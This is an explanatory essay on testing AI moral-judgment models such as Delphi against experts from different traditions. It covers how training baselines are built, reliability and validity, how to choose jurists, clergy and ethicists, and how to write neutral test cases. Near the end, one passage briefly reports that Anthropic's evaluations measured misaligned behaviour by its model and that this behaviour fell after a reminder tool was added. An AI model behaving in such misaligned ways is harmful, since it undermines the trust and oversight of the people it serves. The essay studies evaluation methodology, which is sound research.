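# Validating ethical-judgment models against experts who hold different moral systems

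## What an ethical-judgment model's score claims

An ethical-judgment model takes a description of an action or situation and returns a moral verdict, score or ranking. For "helping a friend spread fake news", it might return "it's bad", a number, or a ranking of this act below another. The idea predates today's chatbots. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) found 48 "ethical machines" in the literature. Some apply rules from a moral theory, and others learn from examples. A general-purpose chatbot does the same job when someone asks it whether an act is wrong.

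A model that learns from examples needs people to judge them. Its moral baseline is the set of human judgments that its developers fitted it to or used to scale its scores. A moral system is the principles, authorities and ways of reasoning that a community uses to judge conduct. A tradition is a moral system with a history and recognised experts. Developers usually take the baseline from one population, but the model's output reaches people who live by quite different moral systems.

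Suppose a man lends his neighbour $1,000 for a car repair, and the neighbour agrees to pay back $1,050 in a year. Most Sunni Muslim jurists would call the extra $50 *riba*, interest fixed in advance on a loan, and forbid it even though both men are happy with the deal. A Catholic moral theologian would probably ask whether the rate is fair and whether the lender is exploiting someone in trouble, and at 5% would probably accept it. Neither expert has made a mistake. A model that returns "it's okay" agrees with the theologian and disagrees with the jurist. Whether that output is an error depends on the model's target, that is, whether it is supposed to state what some group believes, what some tradition teaches, or what is right.

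### How a model gets its baseline

Delphi is an unusually well-documented example. The Allen Institute for AI put it online in October 2021, built on an 11-billion-parameter language model that newer systems have long since overtaken. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes its training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, which holds 1,670,620 examples from five earlier datasets.

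About 87% of those examples come from a single dataset, Social Chemistry. Crowd workers (people doing small paid tasks online) read short situations, many of them from Reddit forums and the advice column Dear Abby. They wrote rules of thumb, such as that running a blender at 5am is rude, and tagged each judgment as positive, negative or a matter of discretion. The Norm Bank expands the dataset's 292,000 rules into about 1.45 million entries, largely by rephrasing them. It turns actions into questions, adds background details, and includes a rule both as written and with its judgment reversed. The 1.7 million figure is therefore a count of sentences, and people made far fewer separate judgments. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) note in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* that wherever the source datasets recorded demographics, the workers overwhelmingly identified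 as white and American.

Merging annotators' labels can hide disagreement. The Norm Bank inherits the labels its sources had settled on. In the human check of Delphi's free-text answers, three workers rated each answer and the majority rating was used, so a two-to-one split counted the same as a unanimous vote. Suppose that 90 Americans and 10 Indians judge eating with the left hand. Of the Americans, 85 find it fine; the other five, and all the Indians, find it offensive. The merged label is "fine", by 85 to 15, and a model that reproduces it agrees with none of the Indians. Divisive topics such as mercy killing were also deliberately left out of the Norm Bank's material from the ETHICS dataset, which removes some disagreement before any labels are merged.

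Delphi classifies an action as positive, discretionary or negative and gives each class a score. When Jiang and colleagues used it to choose sentences for computer-written stories, they subtracted the negative score from the positive one, so a sentence at 0.70 positive, 0.20 discretionary and 0.10 negative comes out at 0.60. That number measures how strongly the model predicts the Norm Bank's positive label over its negative one, not how good the action is. Where zero falls on this scale depends on the judgments of the Norm Bank's workers.

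Reported accuracy also depends on the choice of scale. Delphi's well-known 92.8% is the average of two human-rated scores for its free-text answers, 91.2% for descriptions of situations and 94.3% for yes/no statements. On three-way classification, it scored 80.4%. Merging the "positive" and "discretionary" labels raises that to 93.5%, but always choosing the most common label would score 66.1% on this two-way test.

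### Describing judgments and issuing them

According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, the institute first billed Delphi as a "moral machine", visitors quickly got racist and pro-genocidal verdicts from it, and within days the site carried a disclaimer. Such outputs can be fixed, at least in principle, but the criticism that has lasted would apply even if Delphi produced none.

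Talat and colleagues argue that a model of this kind can at best reproduce the results of a poll of the same population at the same time. That would make it a tool of descriptive ethics, the study of what people believe. But Delphi's outputs take the form "it's wrong", which is a prescription because it ranks one state of the world below another. In their view, the project went from describing moral judgments to issuing them, and calling the model descriptive does not change that.

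In *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), an earlier version of the critique, Talat, Blix and colleagues object to the averaging of moral judgments. In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton reported that the mean guess in a contest to guess an ox's weight was very close to the truth. Averaging works there because the ox has a weight that anyone can check. Talat and colleagues say that morality has no such check, and that the average judgment tends to be the majority's. In parts of Europe most people hold anti-Roma views, and a model fitted to their judgments could return that prejudice as a verdict.

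Jiang and colleagues replied in a revision of their paper that readers should treat Delphi's outputs like the results of the World Values Survey, which has collected and published moral opinions from many countries since 1981 without endorsing any of them. Getting from "most people think so" to "everyone should think so" would need a further argument, which they do not offer. This is a decent defense of their intentions. But the survey breaks its results down by country or region, while Delphi outputs "it's rude" without specifying which population holds that view.

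Their own tests also cross the line. In one, they combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social groups and counted every failure to affirm a right as bias, whatever the crowd workers might have thought. Delphi failed on 1.3% of statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". With "should have" in place of "have", the failures fell to 0.2%. The first wording can pass for a report on the world as it is, the second cannot, and the scoring treated both as questions about what is right. (They acknowledge using prescriptive standards for evaluation, and say they had nothing better.)

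In the more careful journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) present Delphi as a system that predicts the moral judgments of US participants. They describe the workers as mostly educated and white, and say Delphi is not ready to serve as an authority for daily decisions. They also report a hybrid that weighs Delphi's predictions against ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert. The hybrid gained 3.7 points on hard queries from the public demo and lost 2.0 on the Norm Bank, which is roughly what one would expect from moving a model away from its baseline.

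### Three targets

"Predicts the judgments of US participants" names a target. Most scores come without one, and the same words, "it's wrong", can serve all three.

If a model is meant to report what a group believes, it should be tested against a proper sample of the group's ordinary members, and the relevant expertise is in running surveys. The model should match the group's spread of opinion, including any misunderstandings. If 110 out of 200 Muslims in some city call the neighbour's loan wrong, a model that returns "wrong" with a probability of 0.55 is exactly right.

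If the jurists all forbid the loan, that 0.55 is a failure as a statement of what the tradition teaches. The judges now have to be people the tradition recognises as competent, because lay believers can be mistaken about their own religion's rules, and outsiders even more so. Delphi returned "you shouldn't" for drinking coffee if you're Mormon, which Talat and colleagues cite as a religious prescription mixed in with moral judgments. A recognised teacher in that church could confirm or correct that answer, whereas a crowd worker from outside could mostly guess. The pass mark also changes, because experts disagree among themselves. If two jurists disagree on one case in ten, no model can match both of them every time. The fair standard is for the model to agree with the experts about as well as they agree with one another.

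No panel can certify the claim that the loan simply *is* wrong. Philosophers and scholars from several traditions can still test it by looking for a false factual belief behind the verdict, or a parallel case where the same reasoning gives an absurd result. Their agreement is some evidence, though how much is disputed, as is whether moral claims hold across groups at all. No percentage of agreement is enough for a model to pass. Jiang and colleagues take no side on whether moral judgments can be objectively true, which is reasonable for a descriptive project but provides no basis for using Delphi prescriptively.

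Whoever runs a validation should write out the claim being tested as a full sentence before recruiting anyone, such as "This model states what jurists of the Maliki school teach about loans." They can then work out whom to hire and what would count as failure, which they couldn't do from a claim like "This model is 93% accurate on ethics."

### Reliability and validity

A model is reliable if it gives the same answer when a question is repeated or reworded without changing anything morally important. Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi rated practising the drums at 12:00 and at 12:15 as "okay" but at 12:30 as "rude". They also report that it rated torturing a cat "in secret" as "cruel" but torturing a cat "if others don't see it" as "okay". The two cat phrasings describe the same act, so at least one of those verdicts must be wrong, whatever the target is.

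A model is valid if it measures what it claims to measure, and even a perfectly consistent model can fail to do that. In the 2025 paper, Jiang and colleagues note that Delphi calls eating with the left hand in India "normal", though many people there consider it unclean and offensive. Giving the same answer a thousand times in a row would make Delphi more reliable on this question but no more valid.

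The usual evidence for a model is its score on held-out examples, which are cases from the same dataset that the developers kept out of training. This score shows that the model can handle new sentences, but the judgments come from the same people as in the training data. It is therefore weak evidence of how well the model would match anyone else's judgments, as a small calculation shows.

Suppose 100 cases each call for a yes-or-no verdict. The model agrees with the baseline group, A, on 93 of them, and a second group, B, agrees with A on 70. How often does the model agree with B?

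- If all seven of the model's misses fall among the 70 shared cases, it matches B on the other 63. On the 30 contested cases it sides with A every time, so the total is 63.
- If all seven misses fall among the 30 contested cases, it matches B on all 70 shared cases, and on those seven by accident. The total is 77.

If a model matches expert group A at rate *a*, and A and group B agree at rate *r* (with *a* + *r* at least 1), the model's match with B lies between *a* + *r* − 1 and 1 − |*a* − *r*|. This range depends on *r*, which measures agreement between two groups of people and can't be found by testing the model against A. Improving the model's match with A doesn't solve this problem. If A and B agree on 70 of 100 cases, a model that matches A on all 100 will match B on exactly 70 and be wrong by B's standards on the other 30.

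The same point weakens a comparison in the 2025 paper. GPT-4, without examples in its prompt, matched the Norm Bank 79.5% of the time, against Delphi's 92.8%. Jiang and colleagues take scores like GPT-4's as a sign that general language models have limited moral sense. They may be right, but Delphi had trained on the Norm Bank and GPT-4 had only the question, so part of the gap may reflect a different baseline or unfamiliarity with how these workers label things. The older GPT-3 went from 75.2% to 82.8% when the number of sample judgments in its prompt rose from three to thirty, and 27 more short examples are unlikely to have taught it much about ethics.

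An ethical-judgment score can lack validity even within one culture. ETHICS, a widely cited benchmark by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, has separate sections for justice, deontology (the ethics of duties), virtue ethics, utilitarianism and commonsense morality, so a score on one section seems to measure a model's grasp of a particular moral theory. Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin (2024) argue in *Is ETHICS about ethics?* that it does not. The deontology items test whether a model can follow certain rules, the virtue items whether it can identify character traits, and the utilitarianism items whether it can tell which of two scenarios is more pleasant. Any serious moral theory has room for rules, traits and pleasure, and the theories differ in which of these they treat as fundamental and use to justify the rest. A rule utilitarian, for example, follows rules but chooses them by their consequences.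 The items don't test this difference in justification. The utilitarianism items also reflect only the hedonist form of the theory, which is one version among several.

They also relabelled 100 random items from each of the three sections named after a theory. Both trained professionally as academic philosophers, whereas crowd workers supplied the original labels. In the utilitarianism section, their labels differed from the crowd's on 19% of the pairs, and 17% of the items needed more context to be answerable. In the deontology section, 8% needed more context, and 18% could be answered just by knowing what is physically impossible.

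Given that 19% disagreement, a model that answered exactly as the two philosophers did would score about 81% on their sample of utilitarianism pairs. Delphi, after training on 100 examples from the same section of the benchmark, scored 84.9% on the section's regular test set, and Jiang and colleagues present this as moral knowledge carrying over to another framework. With only 100 relabelled pairs, the true rate of disagreement could be anywhere from about 13% to 28%, so the difference between the two scores may be noise. Still, a test on which trained philosophers might score lower than Delphi mostly measures agreement with the crowd. The critique doesn't report how often the two philosophers agreed with each other when labelling separately, so nobody can say how much of the 19% is the crowd's error and how much is ordinary disagreement between judges.

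## Choosing the traditions and the experts

A claim such as "This model states what jurists of the Maliki school teach about loans" largely determines whom to recruit. The panel should consist of recognised jurists from that school, which is one of the four main schools of Sunni law. General-purpose chatbots have no such stated scope. The same model may advise a Catholic nurse in Manila and a Sikh shopkeeper in Leeds, and nobody can afford a panel for every tradition its users live by. Evaluators therefore have to choose a few traditions and then decide who speaks for each.

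### Which traditions

The obvious starting point is the traditions of the people who will use the model or be affected by its answers. A bank that offers an automated loan adviser in Morocco, where the Maliki school predominates, needs to consult Maliki jurists, whichever other experts it chooses.

The share of users from each tradition is a poor guide to how many experts to recruit from it. Suppose 70% of a hospital's patients are Catholic, 25% Sunni Muslim and 5% Sikh, and the budget covers 20 experts. A proportional panel would have 14 Catholics, five Muslims and one Sikh. The Sikh expert may be mistaken or hold an unusual view, and there would be no other Sikh's answers to check against. Adding a second Sikh would give only one pair of experts to compare, while six would give 15 pairs. Splitting the 20 places seven, seven and six costs no more and allows at least a rough estimate of each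 tradition's agreement ceiling, which is how much its experts agree with one another.

User numbers also don't show where traditions clash. Dolan (2026), in *Does a forest matter more than a foreigner?*, reports a study of students in 41 cultural groups. The groups agreed on most of the moral hierarchy, with family at the top and murderers at the bottom, but only 21 of them placed foreign citizens and political opponents above coral reefs and old-growth forests. A model that ranks mothers above murderers will therefore match nearly every group, whereas its ranking of foreigners and forests can help show whose morality it matches, provided the panel includes groups from both sides of the split. Because the participants were students rather than recognised authorities, the study suggests where to look for conflict but doesn't establish what any tradition teaches. Picking traditions because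 they clash will also make the model's average agreement lower than it would be in ordinary use, and whoever publishes the average should say so.

How often a tradition's experts agree with the baseline group limits how well or badly a model can match those experts. Suppose a model matches the baseline group on 93% of cases. If a tradition's experts agree with that group on 95%, the model must match them on between 88% and 98%, so testing it against them adds little information. If they agree with the group on only 60%, the model will match them on between 53% and 67%, despite its high baseline score. The agreement rate isn't known in advance, but a pilot of about 40 cases would be enough to tell 95% from 60%. A tradition close to the baseline is still useful as a control, because if the model does badly there too, the problem is probably in how it interprets the cases.

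### What each kind of expert can certify

In the earlier loan example, a neighbour borrows $1,000 now and owes $1,050 in a year. An academic ethicist can judge whether an argument for permitting the loan is valid and what a utilitarian or a Kantian ought to conclude, but she isn't qualified by that training to state what Islamic law rules, which is a jurist's job. Clergy know which teachings bind their members and how to apply them to a person with a problem, though many would refer a hard point of law to someone more learned. An officer at an Islamic bank may have no authority over doctrine, but will notice that the case omits what happens if the neighbour pays late. For a claim about what a tradition teaches, jurists or their equivalents should give the verdicts, and practitioners should check that the cases make sense.

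Each tradition's own standards should determine who counts as an equivalent expert. A Sunni jurist gains standing by studying within a school of law and being recognized as fit to give legal opinions. A rabbi's standing comes from ordination and, on questions of law, from a reputation among other rabbis. In the Catholic Church, bishops have final authority over doctrine, so even a brilliant theologian who departs from them may be the wrong person to certify what the Church teaches. Many Quaker meetings have no clergy. Recruiters who require a doctorate and English publications will miss many of these people, and the candidates who qualify will tend to resemble each other.

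A better rule is to find out whom members of the tradition consult on such questions, and to get nominations from more than one body within it, because these bodies often disagree about who counts as an authority. For example, a minority of modern Sunni jurists permit ordinary bank interest. Whether the organisers invite any of them could determine the model's score on questions about loans, so the published results should include the invitation criteria.

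Scholars who study a culture from outside are easy to find and used to questionnaires, but they may misjudge what its members value. Rutar (2026) describes a recent example in *Westerners are warm fuzzy collectivists, not competitive egoists*. Thomas Talhelm and colleagues asked cultural psychologists whether Americans or Chinese people would agree more with certain statements. The psychologists overwhelmingly picked Americans for "Winning is everything" and Chinese people for a statement putting relationships above one's own accomplishments. On a seven-point scale, Chinese respondents in fact averaged 3.5 on winning and Americans 2.3. On relationships, Americans averaged 4.6 and Chinese respondents 3.7. In *How a misunderstanding knocked 30 years of collectivism research off course*, Talhelm, Wei and colleagues (2026) attribute such errors to a foundational mistake in their field.

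Those predictions were about what ordinary people endorse, and people in two countries may use a seven-point scale differently. A historian of Islamic law could still know the Maliki manuals better than most Moroccans do. But the psychologists specialized in this subject, and they got the direction wrong. An outside scholar's answers need to be checked against an insider's before being used as the standard.

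### How earlier studies chose their judges

Panels vary in size from 53 experts for MoReBench, a test of moral reasoning, to one reviewer for IslamicMMLU, a test of Islamic knowledge. The older studies most clearly show the problems that arise when researchers don't ask which moral systems the judges represent.

*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) presents a program that derives moral principles from cases an ethicist has already judged. Each case compares two actions by how far they satisfy or violate certain duties. In one, a driver keeps weaving in and out of the lane on an empty road. If the car takes over, lane-keeping improves by two points and respect for the driver's autonomy falls by two. The ethicist judged that the car should take over. The program works out a rule that fits all the cases in a set.

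To check the rules, they devised an "Ethical Turing Test" of 28 multiple-choice dilemmas about medication reminders, patients who refuse treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Five ethicists answered, and 123 of their 140 answers (88%) matched the system's. One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who matched it on all 28. Without that ethicist, the figure is 95 of 112 (85%), with individuals ranging from 75% to 89%. About 60% of the dilemmas were also cases the system had learned from, though a majority of the panel agreed with the system on each of the 28.

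Anderson and Anderson don't record the moral tradition of any of the five ethicists. The duties they list, such as preventing harm and respecting autonomy, are those of secular professional ethics. The panel disagreed most about whether a health worker should try again to change a patient's mind or accept the refusal as final. Someone from a tradition that gives the family a say in treatment might reject both options. So the test shows that a few ethicists of unrecorded background mostly accept rules drawn from a colleague's judgments in four narrow areas. Anderson and Anderson also hold that machines shouldn't make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree. This is a sensible precaution, but it depends on who is on the panel. If a tradition has nobody there, its disagreement isn't recorded, and the machine makes the decision anyway.

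*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* points out that MedEthEx, an earlier medical system by the same pair, could not learn from two trainers who disagreed, because it needed one definitive answer for each training case. But medical ethicists disagree about cases, principles and whole frameworks.

In *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023) combined three models, trained on the utilitarianism, deontology and virtue sections of ETHICS, and had three Japanese doctoral students in philosophy compare the combined system with Delphi. The students could judge only 16 of the 20 sentence pairs because the other four lacked context. The combined system's output fitted their moral judgments on 14 pairs, and Delphi's did on 13. With 16 pairs, a score of 14 is compatible with a true rate from about 64% to 97%, so a one-pair lead doesn't show that the combined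 system fits their judgments better.

The students also checked whether each theory's output followed from that theory, and this part of the study is a more useful model for others. They approved all 12 utilitarian outputs, 13 of 15 deontological ones and all 17 from virtue ethics. Philosophers are the right people to certify that, but not to certify anything about religious law. Takeshita and colleagues recruited the students as philosophers, and being Japanese doesn't make a student an authority on Buddhist or Confucian ethics. All three students also thought that neither system would help an expert, because neither gives reasons.

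*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) reversed the roles by having lay people judge an expert's answers. The expert was Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the New York Times column The Ethicist. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 US participants rated advice from Appiah and from GPT-4o, then OpenAI's latest model, on 50 dilemmas. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct, but their ratings for nuance did not differ significantly.

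The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected, in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, that a crowd worker reading quickly may reject an answer Appiah had good reasons for. GPT-4o also used more moral and more positive language than Appiah did, which may explain part of its lead. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* makes a similar case against an earlier study of this type. The raters were all in the United States, and none judged the advice by the standards of a particular tradition. The study therefore measures how American readers receive moral advice. That is a legitimate thing to measure, and the word "perceived" in the title is accurate, but headlines about outperforming human experts omit it.

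Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, recruited 13 academics, four pastors and a rabbi as experts, and 17 of the 18 took part. Eleven of them chose between Appiah's advice and GPT-4's without knowing which was which, and picked GPT-4's 55.5% of the time. The confidence interval runs from about a third to three quarters. The clergy were all Christian or Jewish, and the experts were asked which advice was more *useful*. The design could not record whether a pastor who found the advice useful also thought it contradicted his church's teaching.

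### The dispute over moral expertise

Unlike a survey, these panels all rest on the assumption that some people's moral judgments deserve extra weight. *Limitations of Computational Morality* notes that people who propose artificial moral experts make the same assumption and have yet to examine it properly.

There is a reasonable case for treating ethicists as moral experts. They spend years learning to spot bad arguments, they know the standard objections to their own views, and they have had time to think about cases that most people face only once, in a crisis. However, they lack the feedback that weather forecasters get. A forecaster learns the next day whether a prediction was right, while an ethicist who is wrong about euthanasia may go a whole career without any comparable correction. Ethicists with the same training also disagree with one another, but so do psychiatrists, and few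 people conclude that psychiatrists have no expertise.

In experiments, psychologists and philosophers found that irrelevant details shift lay people's verdicts on moral cases, and some philosophers replied that trained philosophers would do better. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* calls this reply the "expertise defense" and remarks that it was always likely to work only temporarily, since anyone could run the same experiments on philosophers. According to Tobia and colleagues, the defense requires that philosophers' intuitions differ from other people's and that they be better, in the sense that irrelevant factors are less likely to sway them.

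In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) varied the order in which people read moral cases involving distinctions such as the one between causing harm and allowing it. Order affected the verdicts of professional philosophers about as much as those of two comparison groups, though it shouldn't matter if a verdict depends only on the case. It also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. This weakens the hope that principles will correct unsteady intuitions, since here the intuitions seem to have shaped the principles.

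*Professional Philosophers' Susceptibility to Order Effects and Framing Effects* (Schwitzgebel, 2014) describes a larger follow-up study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman, who recruited hundreds of academics with graduate degrees in philosophy and a comparison group with graduate degrees in other fields. Participants judged two versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can save five people but another person will die as a result, in varying order. They also judged choices between medical programmes with the same outcomes described either as lives saved or as deaths. *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) reports that philosophers were as susceptible as the other academics to the effects of order and wording. Making them wait and think about other ways of describing the case didn't reduce these effects.

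This is strong evidence against treating a philosopher's verdict on a hard dilemma as a measurement of what is right. It is much less relevant to whether a philosopher or jurist knows what a tradition teaches. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked participants for their own judgments, not for what Kant wrote about lying, and answers about Kant would probably not depend much on the order of the questions.

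Expertise in a tradition's teaching is narrower than general moral expertise and, unlike it, can be tested. Researchers can give each candidate for the Maliki panel 20 questions that the school's standard manuals settle, and the panel should not include someone who gets only 12 right. They can also ask for the source of each ruling, have a second jurist look it up, and repeat some of the questions a month later in a different order. These tests don't require anyone to decide whether the manuals are morally right.

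The reply is weaker for questions the manuals don't cover, where validation is most interesting. On a new question, such as whether a chatbot may witness a contract, the jurist has to reason from precedent, and the order and wording of the questions may well affect the answer again. Organisers should therefore record which answers report a settled ruling and which are the expert's own extension of one, and assign more experts to questions that require an extension.

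### Traditions that are not rule books

Everything so far assumes that a tradition has answers an expert can report. The anthropologist Webb Keane disputes this in ABC News' *To make AI morally good, tech companies turn to religion* (2026). Scholars have argued for decades, he says, that religion can't be separated from the messy, practical ways people live it. The idea that religion is a rule book comes from scriptural religions, which in practice means the Abrahamic ones (Judaism, Christianity and Islam). A company that extracts moral principles from religions in general will therefore favour some and distort others, especially those whose followers don't see them mainly as systems of ethics.

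The objection is right about a good deal, but it applies to some traditions more than others. Muslim jurists and rabbis have answered written questions with written rulings for many centuries, so a questionnaire about a loan is a familiar form to them. A Buddhist teacher, however, might reasonably want to know who is asking and what that person is ready to hear before answering. If the organisers insist on a verdict, they will get one, but nothing in the spreadsheet will show that it is less solid than the jurist's.

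To remedy this, every question should let experts answer "my tradition would not settle this in this way" and explain why, and the organisers should count how often each panel does so. If five teachers choose this answer on half the cases, verdicts are the wrong instrument for that tradition, and the organisers should report that the model remains unvalidated there. Dropping the tradition because its answers are untidy would produce the bias that Keane describes.

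Keane's objection comes from a report on AI companies' meetings with religious thinkers, of which Anthropic's are the best documented. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes dialogues with clergy and academics from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, but doesn't list the groups. The company hopes the talks will inform the constitution that sets out its model Claude's values, and the behaviours it chooses to evaluate. Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI* reports that about 15 religious thinkers attended meetings in late March 2026, and that a session in late April included participants from Judaism, Hinduism, Mormonism, Sikhism and the Greek Orthodox Church. One invitation came by e-mail, another through a friend of a friend. Brian Patrick Green, a technology ethicist who took part, thought the company was sincere, but recalled that people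 were unsure what would happen with their input.

This is consultation, and Anthropic doesn't present it as validation. Validation needs a stated claim, a fixed set of questions, expert answers that the model's output hasn't influenced, and some result that would count as failure. In the one experiment the company describes, a session with scholars on how mentors act as an outside conscience led its researchers to give Claude a tool that returned a reminder of its ethical commitments. Misaligned behaviour fell markedly on several of Anthropic's own evaluations, but nobody asked a panel from any tradition whether Claude's conduct was now better by that tradition's standards.

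Consultation can still help prepare for validation, for instance by turning up cases that engineers would not have thought of. But the people who helped shape a model's values shouldn't also decide whether it passes, because they are likely to agree with it. GenEth's own ethicist agreed with the system 28 times out of 28.

### Can a language model stand in for a missing expert?

Experts are slow, expensive and sometimes unwilling, while a chatbot can answer as a Maliki jurist for almost nothing. *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, by Aliah Zewail and colleagues, published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS) in March 2026, is the nearest large test of such stand-ins, though it concerns ordinary people. Dolan (2026) describes the design in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*. In the human data, 90,802 people in 48 countries rated statements from one to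 five on six values: care, equality, proportionality (reward according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity. The researchers adjusted the data to each country's mix of age and sex. They then asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o to estimate how the average person in each country would answer, repeating every question ten times, for 103,680 answers in all. They ran similar tests on Meta's LLaMA models and Google's Gemini Pro.

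They calculated one error figure per country by treating the six averages as a point in space and measuring the distance between the human point and the model's. Suppose a country's people average 4.2 on purity and 4.0 on equality, the model estimates 3.6 and 3.2, and the other four values match exactly. The distance is then √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 1.0. The distances were largest for the Middle East and Sub-Saharan Africa. The models overestimated moral concern in Western countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia.

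Language doesn't seem to explain the pattern. When the team surveyed another 4,666 people in nine non-English-speaking countries and questioned the models in the local languages, the models still underestimated the non-Western groups. Data from 63 countries, based on a different theory of morality, showed the same pattern. The main human sample came from the internet, so it may lean towards educated and globally connected people. If their views are more Western than their neighbours' views, the true errors could be larger than the measured ones. In UMass Amherst's *Aliah Zewail Leads New Research on Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, Zewail concludes that social scientists should not replace human participants with language models.

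The tested models are several generations old, and current ones may estimate these averages better. The study also covers what populations value, whereas a validation team consults a jurist about what a tradition teaches. A model trained on the legal manuals could describe Maliki law correctly even if it misjudges what Moroccans value. But the errors were worst in some of the regions where a team will have the most trouble finding experts, and so will be most tempted to use a model as a stand-in.

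Models used as stand-ins are also sensitive to wording. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, found that small rewordings of 30 moral scenarios reduced the match between models' answers and people's. A stand-in that passed on one set of questions might therefore fail on the set used in the validation.

Even a good stand-in may make the same mistakes as the model under test, a defect that a mediocre human expert lacks. Suppose the real jurists would agree with the tested model on 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and with the stand-in on 85. If the stand-in's 15 errors all fall among the tested model's 20, the two models will agree on 95 cases, and the tested model will look excellent. If none of the errors overlap, they will agree on only 65. The tested model's true agreement with the jurists is 80 either way, and nobody can tell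 how much the errors overlap without asking the jurists. For models trained on much the same text, the errors are likely to be closer to full overlap than to none.

A language model can reasonably draft cases, or find the relevant passage in a manual for a jurist to check. If no qualified person from a tradition will join the panel, the results should list that tradition as untested.

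## Writing the questions and collecting the judgments

The experts and the model need the same cases, facts and possible answers. Otherwise a difference between the experts' judgments and the model's may come from the questionnaire.

### Which cases

The mix of cases can determine a model's score. Suppose a model always repeats the baseline group's verdicts, and a tradition's experts share those verdicts on 95% of everyday cases, such as stealing from a friend, but on only 20% of cases where the traditions are known to clash. The model would match the experts on 80 of 100 cases if 80 were everyday and 20 contested, but on only 35 if those numbers were reversed. The organisers should therefore fix the mix before anyone sees the model's answers, and report a separate score for each kind of case.

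Everyday cases are still useful for checking the questionnaire. If the Sikh experts reject something everybody expected them to accept, the most likely explanation is that the question was badly worded or badly translated. Cases where the moral systems are known to conflict, such as the neighbour's loan, help show whose morality the model matches.

Organisers can only include the conflicts they have heard of, so each tradition's experts should also supply cases that people bring to them. A jurist might submit the case of a borrower who gives the lender a present before repaying the debt. Many jurists distrust such gifts because they can be disguised interest, but an outsider might not see a moral question.

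### Facts and wording

If a vignette (a short written case) leaves out a fact that matters, each expert will fill it in. In a case about a loan to a neighbour, a jurist may assume that the debt grows if the neighbour pays late, while a theologian assumes that it doesn't, so they judge two different loans. To prevent this, one expert from each tradition can list the facts they would need, and the vignette every expert reads can include them all.

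The wording of a question can also prejudge the answer. "Usury" in "a man charges his neighbour usury" implies that the charge is wrong, and "fair" in "a man asks for fair compensation for a year without his money" implies that it is acceptable. "A man lends $1,000, and his neighbour agrees to repay $1,050 in a year" leaves the question open. Some loaded wording is harder to spot. A hospital case might ask whether the doctor should respect the patient's autonomy or give in to the family. This assumes that the decision belongs to the patient and that the family is merely applying pressure, which some traditions would dispute.

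Experts from each tradition can mark every word in the cases that a person would accept only after reaching a particular verdict, and all of the experts should then approve its replacement. The organisers can also ask people who haven't seen the drafts to guess which tradition's expert wrote each case. With three traditions, the cases need rewriting if the guesses are right much more than a third of the time.

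Models' verdicts also depend on how a story is told. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, had four models judge 2,939 posts from Am I the Asshole, a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly. The models also judged several rewritten versions. Trivial edits changed 7.5% of verdicts, but retelling the story in the third person changed 27.3%. A first-person retelling without the forum's slang changed 21.3%, so much of the effect may come from losing the forum's style. Adding a line in which the narrator denies doing anything wrong slightly increased the blame. A neutral vignette should therefore use the third person and leave out everyone's opinion of the act.

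Supplying every fact can hide differences in what a model assumes when facts are missing. Powdthavee (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, gave six models matched cases about matters such as tax evasion in nine languages. One version of each case included an explicit statement that public institutions had failed, and the other left this open. Ratings varied more between languages on the open version than on ordinary personal dilemmas, while the explicit version showed no clear increase. However, the main planned test, which compared the open and explicit versions directly, was not statistically significant (p = .086). These results justify writing only a few cases both ways.

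### When the case points to what matters

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, argue that most test cases do part of the moral work for the model by pointing out what is relevant. They divide moral competence into five dimensions:

1. identifying the morally relevant features of a case
2. judging how important each one is
3. giving reasons why each one matters
4. combining the reasons into an overall judgment
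5. recognising what further information would help.

In the first experiment, six models and some members of the public answered questions on all five dimensions for 12 published cases. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer systems have since replaced. Another 590 people compared the answers in pairs and chose the better one on each dimension. The researchers reversed the order of each pair for half the cases to cancel any preference for the first answer shown.

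No model did significantly worse than the public on any dimension, and GPT-4o did significantly better on four. Its score for identifying relevant features was 0.33 above the public's. These scores are log-odds, so a gap of 0.33 means raters would prefer GPT-4o's answer about 58% of the time (1/(1 + e^−0.33)).

For the second experiment, Kilov and colleagues wrote 12 new cases without morally loaded language and mixed irrelevant details in with the relevant features. They also added answers from professional philosophers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet now scored 0.35 below the public on identifying relevant features, so it would win about 41% of comparisons. Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 were also significantly worse than the public, and the other three models did about as well as the public. Claude and Gemini also did worse at weighing the features. No model differed significantly from the public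 on giving reasons or reaching a conclusion. The philosophers did no better than the public on any dimension.

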